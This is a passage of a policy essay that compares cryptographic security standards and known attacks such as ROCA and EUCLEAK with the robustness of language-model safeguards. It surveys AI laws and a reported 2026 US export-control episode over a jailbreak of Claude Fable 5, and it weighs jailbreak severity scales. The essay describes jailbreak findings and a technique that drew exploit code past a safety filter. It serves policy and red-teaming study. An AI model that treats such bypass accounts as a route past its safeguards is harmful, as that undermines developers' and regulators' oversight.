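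| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the manufacturer added checks beyond the level's minimum. Chips for passports and bank cards often combine EAL5 with attack testing at the "high" level. Evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time it takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment.

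An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, so a product with a modest security target can still earn a high level. In 2002, Windows 2000 reached EAL4 against requirements written for a "non-hostile" community of users, an assumption that does not hold on the internet.

*FIPS 140* is NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips and software that encrypt data and store keys. It has four levels, and the higher ones add protection against physical tampering. An accredited laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms, produces the correct outputs for test inputs and handles keys as required. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the results. The process is closer to a checklist than to red-teaming, because the laboratory doesn't have to search for new attacks.

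### Two flaws in certified chips

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys generated by a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes of the form

$$p = k\cdot M + (65537^{a} \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is the product of many small primes and only $k$ and $a$ are random. Because $M$ is nearly as large as $p$, relatively few primes fit this pattern. An attacker can guess part of the information about $a$ and calculate the rest with a known algorithm. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $40 to $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000.

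Affected chips had been on sale since at least 2012, some with FIPS 140-2 certificates and some with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. Estonia had to replace the keys on roughly 750,000 identity cards. The keys worked, so a laboratory that tested only for that would have missed the problem. The researchers found the pattern by studying large numbers of keys, without the source code.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in 2024, affected a different function in Infineon's software. To sign a message, the chip picks a secret number $k$ and computes

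$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the private key and an observer knows all the other values except $k$. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can solve the equation for $d$. Infineon's code took slightly different amounts of time to compute $k^{-1}$ for different values of $k$, and Roche measured these differences with a probe held close to the chip. The attack needed about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes with the device, a YubiKey login token whose case Roche had to open. Yubico, which makes these tokens, could not update the ones it had already sold.

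According to NinjaLab, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would be under 2%. But the evaluations were probably far from independent, since laboratories use similar methods and often build on earlier results for the same chip. Eighty passes may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence of security than one pass.

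The scope of the certificates doesn't explain why these flaws were missed, unlike with seL4's proofs, which had excluded timing channels. Evaluators of secure chips are supposed to test for leaks through timing and electromagnetic signals. For ROCA, Infineon stated that BSI had certified the function that chose the primes, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The certificates meant that qualified people had looked for practical attacks of a stated difficulty and found none. They didn't guarantee that no such attack existed, and Common Criteria certificates expressly disclaim any warranty.

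### Strength in bits

According to the definitions collected in NIST's *security strength*, an algorithm has *S* bits of strength if breaking it takes roughly 2<sup>*S*</sup> basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the number of operations.

A key's length in bits often differs from its strength in bits. According to NIST's figures, tabulated in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, 128 bits of strength requires a 128-bit key for the cipher AES, a 256-bit key for elliptic curves, or a 3,072-bit key for RSA. An attacker on AES can do little better than try every key. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published general attack takes about the square root of 2<sup>256</sup> steps, which is 2<sup>128</sup>. RSA needs much longer keys because methods for factoring large numbers are more efficient still.

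Nobody has proved that these attacks are the best possible. A rating in bits is therefore an upper bound on the true strength, just as the share of requests that attackers have not yet broken is an upper bound on a model's robustness. People trust the rating because experts have attacked the algorithms in public for decades and because the margin is very large.

A measured attack shows how large. A *hash function* turns a file into a short fingerprint, and two files with the same fingerprint form a *collision*, which a forger can use to move a signature from one document to another. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a particularly useful kind of collision for the hash function SHA-1. It took about 2<sup>63.4</sup> operations and cost about $75,000. If every operation cost the same, an attack on *S* bits would cost

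$$\$75{,}000\times 2^{\,S-63.4}.$$

| Strength | Approximate cost of an attack |
|---|---|
| 63.4 bits | $75,000 (measured) |
| 70 bits | $7 million |
| 80 bits | $7 billion |
| 112 bits | $3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 128 bits | $2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

These figures are rough because operations differ in price, but a thousandfold error would move the last row by only ten bits. A 128-bit attack would cost more than ten billion times the world's annual economic output. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of that attack would take about 130 years to fall to $75,000. An 80-bit attack would cost about $7 billion, which a large government could afford, and this helps to explain why NIST no longer accepts 80 bits.

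The table also shows how much ROCA weakened RSA keys. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security, but an affected Infineon key of that length cost at most $40,000 to break.

### How DES and SHA-1 were retired

NIST sets dates after which a given security strength is no longer acceptable. IT Law Wiki's *Security strength* gives the end of 2010 as the cutoff for 80 bits. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces the later NIST schedule, which allows 112 bits for protecting new data only through 2030. Organisations may often still use old algorithms to read old data, since they can't re-encrypt every archive at once.

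NIST withdrew the cipher DES too late. The US government adopted it in 1977 with a 56-bit key, although Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a $20 million machine could try every key. NIST and its predecessor reviewed the standard periodically and kept renewing it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST then recommended applying DES three times, adopted AES as a replacement in 2001, and withdrew DES in 2005.

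NIST acted earlier on SHA-1. SHA-1 was designed to provide 80 bits of strength against collisions, but in 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that needed only about 2<sup>69</sup> operations. That was still too much computation for anyone to demonstrate. NIST nevertheless told US agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, and later moved the deadline to 2013. Researchers published the first collision in 2017. Many products kept using SHA-1, and in 2022 NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for removing it.

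A strength rating thus works as a standard only if somebody retires an algorithm while attacks are still impractical and replacements are ready.

### AI finds weaknesses in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work took the model about 60 hours. The other targeted a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. According to Human Progress, it was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work, which is a gain of 8 to 10 bits. Neither attack affected products in use.

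The HAWK result was good news for the process because it exposed the flaw before anyone had to rely on the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms.

The next findings concerned algorithms already in use. On 2 December, three US government cybersecurity bodies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of them. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* algorithms, which should resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

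Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

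Neither statement names the weakened algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that they include the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA told operators to look for curves other than two larger ones but did not list RSA, and it offered RSA and one of those larger curves as stopgaps. Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a purely quantum attack would matter only if quantum hardware had also advanced sharply.

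SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, reaches a similar conclusion but relies on Valsorda's reading. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack beats its advertised strength, so the attack might still cost billions of dollars. The inference is plausible, but the public doesn't know how many bits of strength the curves have lost.

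These findings are separate from Anthropic's published work on *lattices*, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. That work describes a theoretical attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that, according to independent cryptographers, the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

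### Faster discovery and narrower margins

If Valsorda is right, NIST's 128-bit rating for those curves was too high from the start, though this became clear only after further analysis by people and, more recently, by machines.

On 27 October 2026, NIST published its transition timetable in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives 2035 as the last year NIST will allow them. In a statement on 3 December, five weeks after publishing the plan, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards but called for a faster transition. Soghoian reports that it also promised a more aggressive timetable soon.

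A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose an algorithm starts with *S* bits, becomes unsafe at *F* bits, and loses *r* bits a year to better attacks and cheaper computers. Its remaining life is

$$\frac{S-F}{r}\ \text{years}.$$

The work needed to find an ordinary SHA-1 collision fell from 80 bits to about 61 between 2005 and 2020, or 1.25 bits a year. If computers halve in price every two years, that removes another half a bit a year. At that combined rate, an algorithm with *S* = 128 and *F* = 80 lasts about 27 years. If attacks improve twice as fast, it lasts 16 years, and if they improve four times as fast, about nine. Earlier changes of algorithm took 10 to 20 years, according to *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026), so nine years would be too little time.

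SHA-1 is a pessimistic example. By 2011, ten years after NIST adopted AES, the best published attack on full AES-128 had reduced its strength by less than two bits. But attacks also improve in jumps: a single paper cut SHA-1's strength by 11 bits, and another attack broke SIKE outright. A wide margin can absorb many small improvements and some large ones, but it offers no protection against an attack that removes the difficulty altogether.

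One response is *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. Sabin notes that some equipment has its protections built in for its whole working life, which makes replacing an algorithm expensive or impossible.

### What carries over to language models

Strength in bits shows that an empirical standard can be strict. But it depends on conditions that language models mostly don't meet.

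| Condition | AES-128 | A language model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact security goal | Yes, for example that nobody can recover the key | No agreed definition of a harmful answer |
| Fixed design | Unchanged since 2001 | Developers change them every few months |
| Long public attack | 25 years | Often weeks or months, partly in private |
| Wide margin | About $10<sup>24</sup> | As little as $58 in FAR.AI's tests |

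An exact goal makes successful attacks easy to confirm. Anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers the key, as Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Claims of a modest speed-up are harder to check, even with a computer-checked proof, because an expert still has to confirm that the theorem proved matches the claim. For jailbreaks, testers have to rely on a judge's opinion of whether the attack succeeded.

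The margin is the hardest condition to reproduce. AES-256 uses 14 rounds where AES-128 uses 10, so it needs somewhat more computing from the defender, but it squares the number of keys an attacker has to try. Nobody knows of a change to a safeguard that makes an attack that much harder for so little extra work by the developer.

Cryptographic strength in bits measures the work needed to run the best known attack, but not the work needed to find a better one. For jailbreaks, finding the attack takes most of the effort, so the hours that red-teamers report measure work that bits leave out. AI has started to reduce the effort of finding attacks.

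Other parts of these standards would transfer more easily. Common Criteria's points system for rating attacks would apply to jailbreaks with little change. Evaluators could also follow NIST's treatment of SHA-1 and retire a safeguard when the effort needed to break it falls to a set level, while attacks are still difficult, rather than wait for a public break. The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK are a reason to vary the laboratories and methods.

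A hosted model can have a smaller security margin than encryption. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them decades later, so an encryption algorithm has to resist attacks that nobody will discover for many years. A jailbreak discovered in 2035 is useless against a hosted model that its developer shut down in 2028. Open-weight models lack this advantage, because people can keep running their copies.

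## What laws, standards and governments now require

NIST can require 112 bits of security strength because cryptographers agree on how to measure it. There is no agreed unit for an AI system's resistance to attack, so most lawmakers who want such resistance have written general duties. The table shows which texts require a test, a pass mark or a proof.

| Text | What it is | Test | Pass mark | Proof |
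|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law on high-risk systems | Yes, provider chooses the method | Provider declares its own | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law on the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | None | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Tests of safeguards, including jailbreaks | Developer sets its own | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary international standard | No | None | Explains how to produce one |
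| NIST AI 100-2 | US taxonomy of attacks and defences | Describes attacks | None | Describes methods |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | State laws | Developer describes its own | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Independent audits from 2028 | None | No |
| China's TC260-003 | Technical rules for generative AI services | Fixed sets of questions | 95% refused | No |

No text in the table requires a proof, and only the Chinese one sets numerical limits. TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Limiting both kinds of error is sensible, but these limits apply to a bank of questions, not to the best attack somebody can find. A model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still comply once somebody adds a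 short attack, as FAR.AI found when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The article requires measures "where appropriate" against several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model fail. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state the level of robustness that the provider tested for. The provider therefore picks the test and reports the result, and the law sets no minimum level of robustness.

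Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has this risk. Developers must evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and must conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, but the article sets no minimum reduction.

The phrase "state of the art" could make Article 55 stricter over time. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests, so a developer who now tested only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks would have trouble calling that state of the art. But the phrase applies to the quality of the test, so a developer could run an excellent test, get a terrible result and still meet that part of the duty.

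Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

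The main reason for the delay is that the supporting standards aren't ready. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023. They missed an April 2025 deadline and then aimed for the end of 2026. Their drafts on robustness and cybersecurity are where a specific test or number is most likely to enter EU law.

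Developers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Developers must consider how they release the model, since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. They also normally have to bring in independent evaluators. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same attack success rate and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable without either breaking the Code.

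METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that need such a document, based mainly on the Code and partly on California's law. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, and doesn't believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could presumably look thorough just by filling it in and publishing it, unless the Commission reads these documents closely.

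### Technical standards for robustness

ISO/IEC 24029 comes closest to a standard for certified robustness. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, empirical and formal ways to assess a neural network. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use *formal methods*, meaning mathematical proof, and describes four kinds of property:

- **Stability:** whether the output stays the same for every input in a stated domain.
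- **Sensitivity:** how much the output can vary across that domain.
- **Relevance:** which parts of the input influence the output most.
- **Reachability:** whether a system that acts step by step can end up in a given state, such as a collision.

A certificate for a safety filter proves stability. ISO/IEC 24029 requires users to define the domain but doesn't say how large it must be, so a company could follow every step correctly and prove only that its filter withstands a change to one token. Chen and colleagues also consider several of the methods the standard covers, such as constraint solvers, difficult to scale to large language models. The standard would help a reviewer check how somebody set up a proof, but a regulator would still have to decide which proof to ask for.

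NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, describes attacks and defences, including randomized smoothing and formal verification, but places no duty on anyone. A standard would mainly use it as a shared vocabulary, so that "indirect prompt injection" has the same meaning in a law and a test report.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a maximum failure rate for safeguards.

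A company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise of "robust, industry-leading safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep the attack success rate below 1%.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A jailbreak doesn't count as one unless it leads to catastrophic harm, so a developer could learn of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and have no duty under that rule to tell the state.

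New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, but without an agreed standard they can less easily judge whether the promise was strict enough.

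### An export ban over a jailbreak

The US government has taken the strongest action so far against a model over its safeguards, though it had fewer written rules than the EU at the time. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on advanced AI (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or mention jailbreaks or safeguards.

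A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the first test case for the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

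On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

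The two sides disagree about what happened that day. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company had dismissed the government's concerns. Another official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort" and said the government had first pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. In this account, the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

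Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If so, the case is weaker evidence of how the government judges jailbreaks, since a better filter on Fable 5 would not prevent stolen or improper access to Mythos.

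### How serious the jailbreak was

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day as the directive, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

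The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on severity. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. These are the company's own tests, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the security executive Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, says they involved prompts designed to support defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says the findings don't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

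The filter still let through something close to what it was built to block, although in this case an attacker could have got it elsewhere. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's filters are supposed to stop, and it includes developing exploits. The company's first statement didn't mention the exploit code. None of the published evidence supports the officials' stronger claim about full access to Mythos's abilities.

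Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its filters. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" that an attacker has to get through before reaching anything dangerous. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic counts a jailbreak that only gets into the margin as minor, but an official who has heard that the model's safeguards are exceptionally strong sees it as a breach.

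### What standard the government applied

The directive can be read as requiring that a model have no known jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that applying this rule across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the evidence supports it. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and narrow jailbreaks are easier to find. CNAS, which wants the government to take a larger role in these incidents, also holds that all models are vulnerable in principle, because they learn which requests to refuse from a limited set of examples. Moussouris said that no frontier model could be released under the government's approach.

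Almost 150 security leaders signed a letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the decision. They also objected that the directive took a useful tool away from defenders. The directive affected people outside the dispute, too. Bracy quotes the British MP Al Carns, who complained that a foreign government had switched the model off while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it.

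The directive could also mean that developers must fix a reported jailbreak promptly. CNAS writes that it came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, and the official's "last resort" remark is consistent with this reading. A duty to repair is much easier to defend than a ban on jailbreaks, because developers can meet it. But it needs a deadline, a way to send the developer the evidence, and a measure of severity. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. Ninety minutes might be reasonable if somebody were using a jailbreak to attack a power grid, but it is hard to defend when people could get the same results from weaker public models without the jailbreak.

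### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 came back the next day with the new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that when the technique gets past the filter, the answers may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

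The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

In practice, Fable 5 returned after meeting an empirical test, a low success rate for one known attack. Nobody has published this as a rule, so other developers can't tell whether 95% would have been enough or how many false refusals the government would accept. If CAISI also found the old filters extremely strong, as Anthropic reports, it is hard to identify the technical difference between a model the government had to restrict and one it could release.

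Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can attack both before release. It committed to reporting significant jailbreaks quickly and setting aside computing power for government tests. These commitments cover what the June order left out, but they are voluntary and apply to one company.

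### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute would have been shorter if both sides had agreed on how to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft scale soon after Fable 5's return, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

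- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available? Output that an expert has to sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work on? A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much work and skill with language models does it take to go from the technique to a working attack?
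- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker learn the technique? A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The total of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the total would understate the danger. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is.

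Because of that last rule, a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero today. The model's behaviour is the same, but the score falls as other tools improve.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would also be CJS-0, since every model the company tried could produce the same exploit, but by the officials' account it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. The scale doesn't settle who was right, but it reduces the dispute to whether other public models can do the same task, which testers can check in a day or two.

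Because the draft measures jailbreaks against other tools, a company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards makes jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less serious. The draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, but doesn't specify whether that covers a rival model that somebody has to jailbreak first. If it does, a $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 could lower the severity of jailbreaks on much better defended models. By contrast, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is built from defences that other developers already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so the best-defended companies raise the requirement for the rest.

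A jailbreak's discoverability score can also change overnight, from zero when it has been reported only in confidence to the maximum once somebody posts it online. A developer who postponed a repair because of a low score might then have very little time to make it. A regulator who used the scale should therefore ask what the score would be if the technique became public.

### Who should do the scoring

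CNAS had proposed a different set of axes a few days before the government lifted the controls. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| What is at issue | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the output is, given what attackers already have | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task | No separate axis | Depth |
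| How much effort an attack then takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A scale could include both depth and Anthropic's axis for ease of weaponization. Depth would have been useful for Fable 5, because AISI's results for single answers and for long attacks were so different. Ease of weaponization is useful because a technique that needs hundreds of careful retries is less dangerous than one that works on the first try.

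The larger difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own products.

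Developers have a clear incentive to give jailbreaks low severity scores. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs, and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so people without such contacts probably find reporting even harder. The government isn't a neutral judge either, given how it handled the June report. An outside laboratory that reruns the attack on several models would be more convincing than the developer or the government.

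In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the ratings are based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and that the system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

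CVSS gives each flaw a base score that stays the same over time, and separately handles current threats, such as whether anyone has published an exploit. This separation is worth copying. Anthropic's draft instead adds properties of the jailbreak, such as breadth, to factors that depend on the rest of the world, such as capability gain. If a score drops from 3 to 1, a reader can't tell from the total whether the developer improved the safeguard or competitors caught up.

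### The unpublished White House framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the framework was complete by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the hacking test and the threshold for covered models. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

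On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies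 to submit versions close to the public release, which makes sense for testing safeguards because results for an early version may not apply to the final one.

The order's 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports describe them as a period before public release, which could be weeks later. If the framework follows the order, a developer could still change the safeguards between the review and public release.

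None of the reported terms caps how often a jailbreak may succeed or sets how much effort it must take. The classified part measures what a model can do, which helps identify models that need strong safeguards but doesn't show whether they have them. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But the government could still publish the pass mark, the kinds of attack covered and the way to appeal, and without these an outside team can't tell what a government review has established.

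The framework also excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Testing before release matters most for these models, since their developers can't recall them. The exclusion does less harm as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. But the security experts who wrote to the administration in June said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and a voluntary American framework would have little influence over those models' developers even if it covered open models.

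## The arguments for tested, proved and combined requirements

No current law requires a developer to prove that a model's safeguards work. Some researchers consider this a serious gap and want developers of powerful AI to provide mathematical guarantees. Others reply that nobody can prove much about the most serious harms, and that better tests would do more good.

### The case for proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare advanced AI with aircraft and nuclear power plants, whose makers have to meet strict safety standards. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to give evidence that justifies high confidence in safety, and that tests alone can't give it. For jailbreaks, the argument runs like this:

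1. Attackers choose the input on which the model behaves worst.
2. A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.
3. Some harms can't be undone, so fixing the model afterwards isn't enough.
4. Developers should therefore have to prove that no attack works.

The worst input matters even if most attackers lack the skill or patience to find it, because once one person finds a universal jailbreak, everybody else can copy it. The worst input matters less if the finder tells nobody or the developer fixes the problem within days.

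Engineers also routinely generalise from tests, judging a car's safety without crashing every car of that design. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this works only while future conditions resemble the tested ones. They imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help. One might conclude that it fails less than once per million miles. (The clean run is fairly weak evidence for that, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of one.) The conclusion could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Attackers change the conditions deliberately. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

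Their comparison with the history of bridge building supports their case less, because engineers don't prove that a bridge will survive every possible load. They calculate the likely loads, add a margin and inspect the result. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The example is an argument for understanding a system well enough to predict how it fails, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

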